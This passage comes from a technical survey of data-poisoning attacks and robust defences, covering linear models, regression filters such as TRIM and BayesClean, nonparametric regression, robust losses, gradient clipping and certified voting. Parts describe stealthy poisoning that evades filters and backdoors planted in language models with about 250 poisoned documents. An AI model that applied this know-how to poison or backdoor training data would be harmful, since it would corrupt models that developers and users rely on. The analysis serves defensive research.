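The assumption that poison lies outside the clean region is a more serious problem. Ding and colleagues justify it by noting that a mislabelled point is far from the class named by its label, which is true when a wide gap separates the classes but not when they overlap. Even with a gap, the defence can fail if the data has a high intrinsic dimension. In the example with 10,000 Gaussian points in 100 dimensions, the radius has to be at least 11 to connect most of the clean data. By symmetry, a clump of poison at distance 10 from the centre typically has about five clean points within that radius, so it joins the main cluster and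 DBSCAN keeps it.

### Why an exact robust SVM is hard to compute

A defender could instead remove outliers during training, by searching for the z points whose deletion leaves the widest gap between the classes. Ding and colleagues prove that this is NP-complete even in the simpler case of separating a single set of points from the origin.

The proof encodes a logic problem as a data set. Each true-or-false variable becomes a pair of opposite points, and no plane can have both points on one side and the origin on the other. The deletion budget allows exactly one deletion per pair, so choosing which point to keep sets the variable's truth value. Each clause becomes another point, which narrows the gap unless the chosen values make the clause true. Finding the widest gap therefore solves the logic problem.

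The construction needs one dimension per variable, plus one. The difficulty comes from the dimension, since in a fixed low dimension a computer could try every small set of points that might determine the gap. The theorem also rules out a scheme whose running time is polynomial in both the data size and the required precision. A fast method that always comes within, say, 1% of the best gap remains possible, because the difference between solvable and unsolvable puzzles in Ding and colleagues' construction shrinks in proportion to one over the number of variables. They therefore overstate the result when they describe it as ruling out fast approximation at any given precision. Even an exact solution would not guarantee safety, since the widest gap may come from deleting clean borderline points and keeping the poison.

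### Which data sets are vulnerable

In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran four leading attacks on seven data sets with 3% poison and no filter. The attacks usually did about equally well on the same data set, but their success varied greatly between data sets. The table gives the results for a linear SVM. Its last two columns show the distance between the class averages along the direction the clean classifier uses, divided by the standard deviation within classes in one column and by the width of the region where poison can be placed in the other.

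| Data set | Error before | Error after | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census incomes) | 21.5% | 24.7% | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 3.0% | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| MNIST-1-7 | 1.2% | 3.6% | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 10.9% | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 8.7% | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 34.8% | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.3% | 1.18 | 0.01 |

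A low initial error is no protection. Removing the 3% of emails nearest the decision boundary brought Enron's error down to 0.2%, but the attack did as much damage as before. Adult, with the highest initial error, barely moved. (For Adult, both ratios explain the increase in error only when computed on correctly classified points, as they are here.)

Suya and colleagues also derive the best possible attack on two normal classes in one dimension, for a classifier that can only move its boundary or reverse its direction. The attack places wrongly labeled points at both ends of the permitted range. For classes six standard deviations apart, direct calculation from their formula shows that 3% poison can raise the error only from 0.13% to 0.32% by moving the boundary. Reversing the classifier does far more harm, but the poison must then outweigh the clean data's evidence about which class is on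 which side. Unless the classes nearly coincide, this requires separation divided by width to be below q, here 0.03. Only the two Enron sets fall below that level. This match is only suggestive, because real classifiers can turn in thousands of directions and Suya and colleagues claim only a correlation.

They then applied the sphere and slab filters to Enron. The attack still raised the error from 3.2% to 28.8%, so the filters prevented only about a fifth of the increase. The filters narrowed the region open to poison, raising the last ratio from 0.01 to 0.11. The damage remained large even though this ratio is well above 0.03, which shows the limits of the one-dimensional model.

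These later results confirm the earlier pattern, but they come from similar tests, on linear models trained on digits, small photo collections and word counts. The certificates need a convex loss, and they do not cover the possibility that poison could steer a neural network's training towards a bad local solution. They also limit only the average error, so they do not guarantee the result for a single targeted input, and backdoors need a different kind of certificate. Suya and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which similar measures of separation correlate with the vulnerability of neural networks. Linear models are still used on top of features from pretrained networks, and Suya and colleagues suggest that features that separate the classes better might make such models harder to poison.

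## Poisoned linear regression and defences that drop suspect points

In regression the response is a number, so an attacker can adjust it as freely as the features, whereas someone poisoning a classifier has only a few labels to choose from. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, made what they describe as the first systematic study of poisoning attacks on linear regression. Their attacker adds points within the range of the clean data and tunes each point's features and response together to maximise the trained model's mean squared error (MSE) on clean data.

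Tests of the attack used data on warfarin doses, loan interest rates and house prices, with 1,400 records from each data set and between 4% and 20% poison. The strongest attack multiplied the mean squared error by 156. With 20% poison, half of the warfarin doses predicted by the lasso (least squares with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients) changed by at least 139%.

### TRIM: fit, drop the worst points, refit

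Jagielski and colleagues also proposed TRIM, a defence that fits a model to all the data, keeps the n points with the smallest residuals, refits the model to those, and repeats until the loss stops falling. The user has to supply n, the number of clean points. Without a penalty on the coefficients, TRIM is least trimmed squares, the method that Klooster and Nielsen favoured for a single centre.

With TRIM, attacks on ridge regression and the lasso raised MSE by a median of 6.1%, and only a fifth of attacks raised it by more than 27.2%. These figures correct earlier ones, which a bug in the first version of the code had made too favourable to TRIM. Huber regression often did worse than no defence.

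Jagielski and colleagues attribute the failure of Huber regression to the poison's similarity to clean data, but they also found that the most effective poison lies near the corners of the permitted range. If the features were independent and uniform, a point at a corner would have three times the average leverage. Huber regression caps the influence of large residuals but does not limit leverage, so the poison's high leverage probably explains part of the failure.

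TRIM has a guarantee that needs no assumptions about the data. Let q again be the number of poisoned points per clean point. For least squares, TRIM's exact solution fits some (1 − q)n of the n clean points with an MSE at most 1/(1 − q) times that of the clean fit. This is because TRIM could keep exactly the n clean points, so the best choice of n points has a total loss no larger than the clean fit's. At least (1 − q)n of the chosen points are clean, and their loss cannot exceed the total.

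At q = 20% the factor is 1.25, and Jagielski and colleagues treat it as an approximate limit on the MSE for all clean data, but the ratio reached 2.39 on one data set in their experiments. TRIM can stop at a local solution, and the guarantee does not cover the clean points that TRIM drops.

A regression with only an intercept shows how much that matters. With 1,000 clean values from a standard normal distribution and 200 poisoned values at 1.5, the plain mean is off by 0.25. By direct calculation, TRIM is off by 0.49, even when given the correct number of poisoned points. It drops about 173 clean points on the left and 27 on the right, and keeps all the poisoned ones. Each clean point dropped on the left moves the fit to the right, which shrinks the poisoned points' residuals. Solving TRIM's optimisation problem exactly gives the same fit, so a better algorithm would not help.

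### An attacker who trades damage for stealth

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, built an attack that exploits this weakness. They argue that a defender who notices poison may discard the whole training set, so a realistic attacker gives up some damage to avoid detection. Their attacker maximises

ω · (MSE of the trained model on clean data) − (1 − ω) · (risk of detection)

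after rescaling both terms to similar sizes. The weight ω, which the paper calls α, runs from 0 for pure stealth to 1 for pure damage.

The risk term is the product of two mean squared errors, which measure the poison's distance from two copies of the clean fit, one shifted up and the other down by one residual standard deviation. The risk is zero when all the poisoned points in a batch lie exactly one standard deviation above the clean fit, or all lie exactly one below. With normal errors, 32% of clean points lie further than this from the fit. The term does not penalise unusual features, so "stealthy" here means having an ordinary residual.

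Poison like this can do only limited damage to undefended least squares. Suppose a share ε of the data lies one residual standard deviation σ from the clean fit. The clean fit has a mean squared residual of σ² on the combined data, and the poisoned fit cannot have a larger one. The MSE on the clean training data therefore rises by at most σ²·ε/(1 − ε) for any features, or 25% of σ² when ε = 20%. In the experiments, the error of undefended models likewise grew with ω.

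The attacker knows the training data, the features and the model but not which defence the victim uses, and designs the attack against an undefended model. Poisoned records replace randomly chosen clean ones, in seven steps from 0% to 45% of the training set. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues justify the high shares by noting that sensors from a single supplier may all have the same security flaw.

They used four data sets: Loan (3,361 training records and 88 features), Heart Disease (1,599 and 28), Boston Housing (253 and 13) and an energy-use data set called Appliances (9,868 and 16). They also attacked small neural networks trained on Loan and Heart Disease.

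### How the defences did

Besides Huber regression and TRIM, they tested three earlier defences:

- SEVER applies spectral filtering to the points' loss gradients instead of the points themselves.
- Proda fits models to many small random groups of points. For each model it keeps the points with the lowest errors and refits, then returns the refitted model with the lowest MSE.
- Debugging Using Trusted Items (DUTI) looks for training points that do most to raise the error on a small set of trusted records.

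Carnerero-Cano and colleagues measure how much each defence reduces test error, as a percentage of the error with no defence. They plot these gains instead of tabulating them, so the comparison below gives only directions and rough thresholds. The comparison includes their own defence, BayesClean.

| Defence | What the user must supply | Result on linear models |
|---|---|---|
| Huber regression | cap on residuals | poor on every data set except Appliances |
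| TRIM, SEVER, Proda | share of points to drop | mostly good at low poisoned shares, worse at high ones |
| DUTI | trusted clean records | good, except on Boston Housing |
| BayesClean | width of the accepted band | steadier, and better than most once poison exceeds 20–30% |

The defences often increased the error. Even against attacks that ignored stealth (ω = 1), some defences helped only when less than about 15% of the data was poisoned, and made the error worse beyond that. Against the stealthiest attacks (ω = 0.1), most of the defences tested increased the error. Without a defence, the neural networks had larger errors than the linear models, and the defences generally helped the networks less.

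According to the paper, enough poison shifts the fitted model until clean points have larger errors than poisoned ones. Clustered poison gets past loss filters for classifiers in the same way. In a synthetic example with one feature, TRIM was given the exact number of poisoned points and still began to miss some at about 24% poison.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues chose settings that put the older defences at a disadvantage. They set them to reject 40% of the data, however much of it was poisoned, and gave Proda groups of five points, too few to determine the coefficients of 13 to 88 features even when all five are clean. DUTI had only eight trusted records for Boston Housing, fewer than the number of features, which may explain its poor result there.

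### Why these defences need the poisoned share

A defender who ranks points by residual still has to decide how many to remove. The loss on the remaining points cannot be used to choose that number, because it falls with every point removed, whether that point was clean or poisoned. A fixed cut-off would require the residual scale of the clean data, and estimating that from contaminated data raises the same problems that Klooster and Nielsen described.

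If the user underestimates the number of poisoned points, TRIM leaves some of them in the fit. In the earlier example with 200 poisoned values at 10, a user who sets TRIM to drop only 100 gets an estimate that is off by 0.91. An overestimate makes TRIM discard clean data. When it drops 40% of a clean sample with normal errors, direct calculation gives a relative efficiency of only 13%, so the coefficients have nearly eight times the variance of least squares. Some of the harm in the 2026 experiments may therefore come from the 40% setting and not from the attack.

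### BayesClean

BayesClean avoids stating a share by letting the data set the width of the band it accepts. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each record a predicted response μ and a predictive variance:

s² = noise variance + xᵀΣx

Here Σ describes the remaining uncertainty about the coefficients. The method learns the noise variance from the training data, so poison that does not fit the model widens the band. BayesClean accepts points within 0.5s of the prediction, flags those between 0.5s and 1.5s for inspection, and rejects the rest. In the experiments, it also dropped the flagged points, then refitted the model to the remaining points.

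(The printed rule compares |y| with |μ + 0.5s|. For a negative prediction, that could reject a point lying exactly on the fit. The surrounding explanation implies |y − μ| ≤ 0.5s, which the calculations here use.)

With normal errors and no poison, this band keeps only 38% of the data. The fixed multiple of s therefore replaces the share to drop as the setting that controls how much data is removed. The refit is still about 83% as efficient as least squares, because the points it keeps are centred on the first fit.

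For the same reason, removing the poisoned points leaves most of their effect in place. In the example with 200 poisoned values at 1.5, BayesClean drops all of them, but the error falls only from 0.25 to 0.23. The clean points inside the band lie around the poisoned fit, so the refit has most of the same error. This may explain why BayesClean's gains were steady, because a method that stays close to the undefended fit seldom does much worse than that fit.

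The attacker in these experiments did not know the defence, so the results are stronger evidence against the older methods than for BayesClean. An attacker who knew BayesClean's rule could place the 200 values just inside the band, at about 0.56. BayesClean would then keep all the poisoned values but only 36% of the clean points, and its estimate would be off by 0.26, compared with 0.09 for the plain mean.

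### What follows for M-estimators and the DPD

Huber regression is the only classical M-estimator in either set of linear-regression experiments. Neither set includes a redescending score or the DPD estimator, so the results are not evidence for or against DPD regression.

Direct calculation for a single centre gives an idea of what to expect. A point one standard deviation from the fit has an influence of 1.00 on the mean, 1.22 on Huber's estimator with c = 1.345 and 1.21 on the DPD estimator with α = 0.22. Poison at the distance that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues treat as safest therefore moves both robust estimators slightly further than it moves the mean. The table gives each method's error on 1,000 clean standard normal values and 200 poisoned ones. The Huber and DPD estimators use the true scale.

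| Method | Error, poison at 1.5 | Error, poison at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (no defence) | 0.25 | 1.67 |
| Huber, c = 1.345 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| DPD, α = 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| TRIM, told the correct number | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| BayesClean | 0.23 | 0.64 |

The DPD estimator matches TRIM against distant poison and does much less harm against nearby poison. It is not known whether that advantage holds in regression, because the DPD weights depend only on residuals. An attacker who also controls the features can add high-leverage points with small residuals, and the weights would not stop them.

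### Curves without a formula

Linear regression uses all the data to estimate a few coefficients. Nonparametric regression assumes only that the response varies smoothly with the predictors, so each prediction relies on nearby observations. Kernel regression, for example, averages the responses within a distance h of the point of interest.

Zhao and Wan (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Poisoning Attack*, replace that average with a local Huber estimate. Their attacker sees everything and can set a share ε of the responses to any values, but cannot change the predictors.

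The breakdown point of 1/2 now applies to each neighbourhood separately. In their example with 10,000 observations on a line and h = 0.05, a neighbourhood holds about 1,000 points. If the attacker changes 500 responses, half around one location and half around another, a quarter of the points in each of those two neighbourhoods are bad and the estimate remains accurate. With 2,000 changes, the bad points outnumber the good ones at both locations, and the fitted curve has large spikes there.

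Concentrating bad points in one neighbourhood becomes easier as the dimension p grows. If data are uniform and a neighbourhood spans a fifth of the range of each predictor, it holds 4% of the data for p = 2 but 0.03% for p = 5. With 10,000 observations, the neighbourhood for p = 5 holds about three points, so two bad ones are a majority.

Zhao and Wan prove that no estimator can avoid errors of at least the following order, where the slope of the true curve is limited:

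average squared error: ε^((p+2)/(p+1)) + n^(−2/(p+2))
largest error at any point: ε^(1/(p+1)) + n^(−1/(p+2))

The second term in each line is the usual error from a finite sample. The first comes from an attacker who hides or fakes a bump in the curve. A bump of height a can have width about a, so it covers a share of the data of order a^p. With overlapping noise, the attacker can disguise a shift of a by changing only a fraction of order a of the responses there. The attack therefore needs ε of order a^(p+1), so a is of order ε^(1/(p+1)). Squaring this height and multiplying by the share of data affected gives the first term of the first line.

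With 1% of responses changed, ε^(1/(p+1)) is 0.10 for one predictor, 0.22 for two and 0.46 for five, before constants. The error is much larger when the attacker chooses the location. *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Huber's ε-contamination Model* (2018) finds an ε² term in the average squared error under that model. At ε = 5% that term is 0.0025, compared with 0.011 for one predictor and 0.030 for five when the attacker chooses the location.

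*Adversarial Robustness of Nonparametric Regression* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for curves with a square-integrable second derivative. A suitably tuned smoothing spline still converges to the true curve if the corrupted share of the data shrinks to zero as the sample grows, but no estimator can guarantee convergence if that share stays constant. The spline result can hold only if the corrupted responses are bounded, because a smoothing spline is linear in the responses.

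The local Huber estimate achieves the best possible rate for the largest error, up to logarithmic factors, if the bandwidth h is wide enough. But a wide bandwidth blurs the curve everywhere else, so the average squared error is not optimal when the attacker changes many responses. With one or two predictors, this happens once the attacker changes roughly √n responses, ignoring logarithmic factors, or about 100 out of 10,000.

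Zhao and Wan's correction replaces the fitted curve with the nearest one whose slope never exceeds a limit L. The distance between curves is the total absolute change, because a squared penalty would pull the corrected curve towards the spikes. Where the poison dominates, the estimate then relies on the surrounding region. Its average squared error is within a logarithmic factor of the lower bound. The user has to choose L, and the correction would flatten any genuine feature steeper than L along with the spikes.

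They tested the method on five public data sets by changing about 10% of the training responses. The table shows the root mean squared error on test data when the attack was concentrated, with all variables scaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Data set | Kernel regression, no poison | Kernel regression | Local Huber | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG | 0.132 | 1.401 | 0.664 | 0.579 |
| Abalone | 0.101 | 1.306 | 0.278 | 0.270 |
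| Red wine | 0.132 | 1.434 | 0.222 | 0.205 |
| White wine | 0.141 | 1.244 | 0.210 | 0.196 |
| Liver disorders | 0.202 | 0.283 | 0.203 | 0.205 |

Most of the improvement comes from the local Huber loss, and the correction adds little. When the attacker chose records at random, the local Huber estimate came close to the unpoisoned error on every data set except Auto MPG, where its error was 0.180. These tests include a classical M-estimator, but only against crude poison. The random attack drew false responses from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, while genuine responses lay between 0 and 1. Nobody has yet tried the stealthy 2026 attack on this method.

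The correction also needs much more computation as predictors are added, because it solves for the curve's values on a grid. With 20 grid points per predictor, it solves for 400 values with two predictors and 3.2 million with five. Zhao and Wan therefore intend it mainly for low-dimensional problems.

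## Robust losses and clipped gradients in deep networks

A neural network classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities p₁, …, p_J that add up to 1. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where y is the labelled class. Minimising this loss is maximum likelihood estimation, which corresponds to the DPD with α = 0. A single wrong label can therefore produce an arbitrarily large loss.

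### The DPD as a classification loss

The label of one example puts probability 1 on class y. Comparing that with the network's probabilities gives the DPD loss

Σ p_j^(1+α) − (1 + 1/α)·p_y^α + 1/α

Jana and Ghosh (2026), in *rSDNet*, train classifiers with this loss and with a wider family, the S-divergences. To see what the loss does to a bad example, take its derivative with respect to the logit z_k. Raising z_k changes p_j at the rate p_j(1[j = k] − p_k), where 1[j = k] is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. After division by 1 + α, the derivative is

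−p_y^α·(1[k = y] − p_k) + p_k·(p_k^α − S), with S = Σ p_j^(1+α)

The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logit of class k is −(1[k = y] − p_k). Generalised cross-entropy (GCE), the loss (1 − p_y^q)/q, multiplies this gradient by p_y^q. The density power divergence (DPD) uses the same weighting with q = α and adds a second term, which does not depend on the label and penalises overconfident predictions.

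The table gives the weight on the label for two bad examples. The first is a photograph of a dog mislabelled "ship", which the network classifies as a dog with high confidence. The second is a poisoned example that the network has already learned to classify as the attacker wants.

| Loss | Mislabelled example, p_y = 0.001 | Poisoned example already fitted, p_y = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 1 |
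| DPD or GCE, α or q = 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| DPD or GCE, α or q = 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| DPD or GCE, α or q = 1 | 0.001 | 0.90 |

The robust losses nearly eliminate the effect of the honest mistake but barely reduce that of the successful poison. Their protection depends on whether poison can move from the first column to the second.

Suppose a two-class network has learned the clean task, and the attacker adds images with a small mark that appears nowhere else. At first the network gives the attacker's class a probability of 0.001 on these images. Let training adjust only the weight of the mark, in small gradient steps. By direct calculation, raising the probability to one half takes 7.6 times as many steps with the DPD at α = 0.5 as with cross-entropy, and 65 times as many at α = 1. This is an obstacle for the attacker if training is short. But no clean image contains the mark, so clean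 images do not counteract the change, and the probability eventually reaches one half. An attacker can also start from ambiguous images. If the initial probability is 0.1, the factors fall to 1.7 and 2.9. Before the network has learned anything, the DPD weights clean and poisoned examples about equally.

### What the experiments measured

Jana and Ghosh used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They replaced the labels of 10% to 50% of the training images with random wrong ones, trained small networks for 250 passes through the data, and measured accuracy on clean images. These are their results for Fashion-MNIST, in per cent:

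| Loss | Clean labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 88.9 | 80.2 | 74.0 | 65.5 |
| DPD, α = 0.1 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 74.4 | 65.3 |
| DPD, α = 0.5 | 89.4 | 85.4 | 77.9 | 66.3 |
| DPD, α = 1 | 89.3 | 86.5 | 79.8 | 66.9 |
| GCE, q = 0.7 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 86.6 | 86.0 |
| S-divergence, α = 0.05, λ = −0.8 | 86.5 | 86.1 | 86.2 | 84.7 |

The DPD costs nothing on clean labels here. It helps at 10% noise if α is large, but at 40% it is hardly better than cross-entropy. The S-divergence does much better because its second parameter, λ, changes the exponent of the label's weight from α to

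B = α − λ(1 − α)

With α = 0.05 and λ = −0.8, B is 0.81. At α = 0, the S-divergence loss equals GCE with q = −λ, up to constants, so the settings that perform best against label noise are close to GCE, which dates from 2018. The small positive α still matters on harder data. On CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, the setting in the last row reached 52.7% accuracy, while GCE at q = 0.7 reached 46.8%. With α = 0 and the same λ, accuracy was only 19% even on clean labels.

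The DPD itself probably does so poorly when B is 1 because it fits the actual frequencies of the labels, including the wrong ones. With 40% wrong labels and ten classes, the labels of a typical dog photograph are 60% "dog" and 4.4% each of the others. Exactly these probabilities minimise the DPD, so at α = 1 a mislabelled example keeps 7% of the weight of a correct one. GCE with q = 0.7 raises the probability of the most common label to 99.8%, which leaves a mislabelled example about 0.2% of the weight of a correct one. With the DPD's larger weights, a network that passes over the data 250 times has many chances to memorise the wrong labels.

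Jana and Ghosh prove that their classifiers recover the true class probabilities for every member of the family they use. The proof uses the divergence from the true probabilities, whereas training uses the divergence from individual labels. The two objectives have the same minimiser for the DPD but in general not for other S-divergences, as the comparison with GCE shows. Jana and Ghosh also bound how much uniform label noise can raise the expected loss. For ten classes and α = 1, the bound is 0.26 at 20% noise, on a loss that runs from 0 to 2. The bound assumes that wrong labels are independent of the image, an assumption a poisoner would violate.

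Majumdar, Deo and colleagues (2026) applied the S-divergence loss to small transformers and the language model BERT in *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem*. On clean data, its accuracy was 98% on MNIST, within half a point of cross-entropy, but 55.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 60.6% for cross-entropy. It was slightly more accurate than cross-entropy on two medical image collections, though the researchers tried 17 settings and reported the best test accuracy for each collection. At λ = −0.8, which is inside the range that Jana and Ghosh recommend, four of five settings on DermaMNIST, a collection of skin images, produced a network that gave every image the same label. Examples of rarer classes have a low p_y early in training, so a loss that discounts mistakes can also discount these examples.

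With up to 40% random label noise, the S-divergence was one of the two most tolerant losses on MNIST but had trouble converging at intermediate noise levels on DermaMNIST. (The printed loss has no exponent on p_y, so λ would only rescale it. The results vary too much with λ for that, so the code presumably uses the standard form.) The main theorem of Majumdar and colleagues shows that the fitted function can converge to the true one even though many parameter settings give the same network function. The theorem is stated for the ordinary likelihood and assumes uncontaminated data, so it does not cover poisoning.

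### Regression networks

Ghosh and Jana, who also wrote *rSDNet*, studied networks that predict a number in *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (2026). They minimise the DPD of the errors over the network's parameters and the error scale σ together. They simulated seven known functions, with 100 to 800 observations per data set and 1,000 data sets per function, and contaminated up to 30% of the observations at random. In most settings, they report more stable predictions than those of existing robust methods. For the first function, however, the contaminated errors averaged 2 while ordinary noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, and any redescending score should do well against outliers 20 standard deviations away.

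They also claim a breakdown point of 50% for every α above 0 and up to 1. The claim assumes that the contamination moves beyond every bounded region and that its density satisfies an integral condition, which rules out point masses. These conditions still allow the tight clusters that make the DPD fail when the scale is unknown. Direct calculation at α = 1 shows that if 40% of the responses form a distant normal cluster whose spread is below 9% of that of the clean noise, the exact minimiser fits the cluster instead of the clean data, unless the lower limit on σ prevents it.

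### Random errors and deliberate poison

A network can fit random wrong labels only by memorising individual examples, because the mislabelled examples share no feature that predicts those labels. A poisoner supplies such a feature, so a method's success at 40% random label noise is weak evidence that it will withstand deliberate poisoning of even 1% of the data.

The closest test of deliberate corruption is an experiment by Jana and Ghosh, who altered every MNIST training image to mislead a separate network but kept the correct labels. Under the strongest alteration, projected gradient descent, cross-entropy reached 65.2% accuracy on clean test images. The DPD reached 62.7% at α = 0.1 and, according to their table, 58.7% at α = 1. In their text, however, they give 65.8% for α = 1 and count it as an improvement. This attack changes all the training images and aims at no particular outcome.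 Majumdar and colleagues also altered images, but only after training. Neither team tested a backdoor or a small share of poisoned data optimised against the loss.

A backdoor makes a model behave as the attacker wants on inputs that contain a trigger, and normally on all others. The trigger might be a small coloured square added to training images that the attacker labels "airliner". The trained model then classifies any aircraft with the square on it as an airliner. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, cite attacks that succeed nearly 98% of the time after altering as little as 0.1% of the data.

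The error on ordinary inputs may not change, so a bound on average loss offers no reassurance, and neither does a breakdown point. If a classifier has an input that is 0 in every clean record and 1 in every poisoned record, the clean records contribute nothing to the gradient for that input's weight. The poisoned records alone determine this weight, whatever their share of the whole data set. Local Huber regression had the same problem when bad responses outnumbered good ones in one neighbourhood, but here the attacker creates a neighbourhood that has no good points.

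### Counting poisoned documents

If that reasoning is right, the number of poisoned examples should matter more than their share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text in proportion to their size. The poisoned documents were meant to plant a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 of them were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, these documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

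The threshold breakdown point of Ke and Avella Medina suits backdoors better than a breakdown point stated as a share, which is of little use here because a backdoor can work without any breakdown. The quantity of interest can be the model's behaviour after the trigger, and the threshold is then the number of poisoned documents needed to change it. If that number stays near 250 as the data grow, the threshold as a share of the data goes to zero.

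The number of poisoned examples needed need not be constant under every training method. With a penalty on the size of the weights, the poisoned share of the data would matter again, because adding clean data shrinks the poison's effect on the average loss but not the penalty. The experiments also stop at 13 billion parameters, and gibberish is easy to teach and fairly harmless.

A backdoor that makes the model output random tokens may also be an unusually good target for the DPD. Even a backdoored model can't predict random tokens, and can at best give each one a probability of one over the vocabulary size. With 50,000 possible tokens and α = 0.5, each gets a weight of about 0.004. The DPD might therefore suppress this backdoor, but it might also suppress rare but genuine text. A backdoor that produces fluent sentences would soon regain most of its weight. These are predictions from the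 formula, which a small experiment could test.

### Clipping each gradient and adding noise

A robust loss limits the weight on an example's label, but training multiplies that weight by the gradient of the logits with respect to the network's parameters. Jana and Ghosh note that this gradient can be unbounded, and in two of their three small example networks it grows in proportion to the input. High-leverage points can distort Huber regression for the same reason. Clipping limits each example's whole contribution. At each step, the defender computes each example's gradient separately and shrinks any that is longer than C to length C.

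If k poisoned examples join n clean ones and every step uses all the data, the poison can change the sum of gradients by at most kC. This bounds only one step, because the changed parameters then alter every later gradient. To bound the effect on the trained model, the defender also adds normal noise to the sum, with a standard deviation of sC in every coordinate. The poison shifts the noisy sum by at most k/s standard deviations per step, and T steps together reveal no more about the poison than a single normal observation shifted by k√T/s. If some outcome has probability q after clean training, its probability after poisoned training is therefore at most

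Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + k√T/s)

The outcome can be anything, including the misclassification of one particular image with a trigger on it, so this bound covers backdoors. Suppose clean training misclassifies that image 2% of the time, T = 100 and s = 50:

| Poisoned examples added, k | Highest possible chance of misclassification |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 10 | 48% |
| 20 | 97% |

The protection works against only a handful of poisoned examples, and the noise it requires is large relative to the gradient. With 50,000 examples, the noise in the average gradient is 0.001C per coordinate. In a network with a million parameters, the noise vector therefore has length about C, the maximum possible length of the average clipped gradient. The noise vector's length grows with √p, so here the factor √p hurts the defender. More data helps because averaging over more examples reduces the effect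 of the same noise. With ten times the data, the defender can add ten times the noise at the same relative level and tolerate ten times as many poisoned examples.

Clipping with noise is the standard way to train networks with differential privacy, which limits what a model reveals about any one record. Under the usual privacy parameter, ν, adding one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ν, apart from a tiny additional allowance. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, Chu and colleagues (2016) measured the loss of accuracy at ν = 8. Accuracy fell by about 1.3 percentage points on MNIST, to 97%, and by about 7 points on CIFAR-10, to 73%. The privacy guarantee also bounds the effect of poisoning, but e⁸ is about 3,000, so with a clean error rate of 2% the bound is useless for even one poisoned record. A smaller ν gives a meaningful bound but needs more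 noise.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) lists several certificates that rely on differential privacy, the earliest from 2019. Clipping may work better in practice than these certificates guarantee, since they cover the worst possible attack. But poisoned examples can do harm without large gradients, because the gradients of clean examples nearly cancel late in training, and small poisoned gradients that point in a consistent direction can accumulate without ever reaching the clipping threshold.

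### Certifying a prediction by voting

Rose and Oprea's own certificate randomises the data instead of the gradients. The defender draws a random subset of the training records, adds noise to their features and labels and to the test input, trains a model and records its prediction. Repeating this many times gives an estimated vote share for each class, and the class with the largest share is the final prediction. Poison that can only slightly change the distribution of the randomised data can only slightly change the vote shares.

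Their attacker can replace training records but not add or remove any. The attack has four limits: how many training records the attacker can alter, how far each record's features can move, how far its label can move, and how far the test input can move. Changing the test input allows the attacker to add a trigger.

An f-divergence measures the distance between two distributions as the average of a convex function f of their density ratio. Let θ contain lower and upper bounds on the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up, respectively, and the remainder. If the attack can change the distribution of the randomised data by at most τ, the defender looks for the worst vote shares ζ:

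minimise ζ_winner − ζ_runner-up, subject to D_f(ζ, θ) ≤ τ

If the minimum is not negative, no permitted attack can change the prediction. The problem has only three unknowns, however large the network, and the only hard part is finding τ. Rose and Oprea group the possible subsets, bound the divergence within each group and average these bounds, weighted by how often each group occurs. Earlier certificates needed a new derivation for each combination of attack and noise. The new method recovers several of those certificates exactly and also covers cases such as random subsets combined with Gaussian, Laplace or uniform noise.

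A direct calculation gives an idea of the strength of such certificates. Take total variation as the f-divergence, which is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. Let the winner have 90% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, so the prediction is safe while τ is at most 0.4. Without added noise, a subset that contains no altered record is unaffected, and any other may be completely different. If the defender draws r records with replacement from n, of which m are altered, then τ = 1 − (1 − m/n)^r. For n = 50,000:

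| Records used to train each model, r | Altered records the certificate allows |
|---|---|
| 100 | 254 |
| 1,000 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 2 |

The table makes the certificate look stronger because it assumes the same 90% vote throughout. Models trained on 100 records each will rarely agree that often on a hard task.

Adding noise to the features lets the certificate cover more altered records if each changes only a little. With r = 1,000 and 100 altered records, τ is 0.86 without noise and the certificate fails. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each feature, labels are unchanged and no altered record moves a distance of more than σ/2, τ falls to about 0.25 and the certificate holds. This calculation assumes a clean test input, and a trigger there would use up part of the alteration the certificate allows. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, the noise vector has a length of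 about 55σ, more than a hundred times the alteration it protects against. Even without poisoning, every model in the vote has to learn from images with this much noise.

These guarantees apply to one prediction at a time. To estimate the votes, a defender has to train many models, which is feasible for small classifiers but not for a language model that takes months to train.

### Detecting that the data have changed

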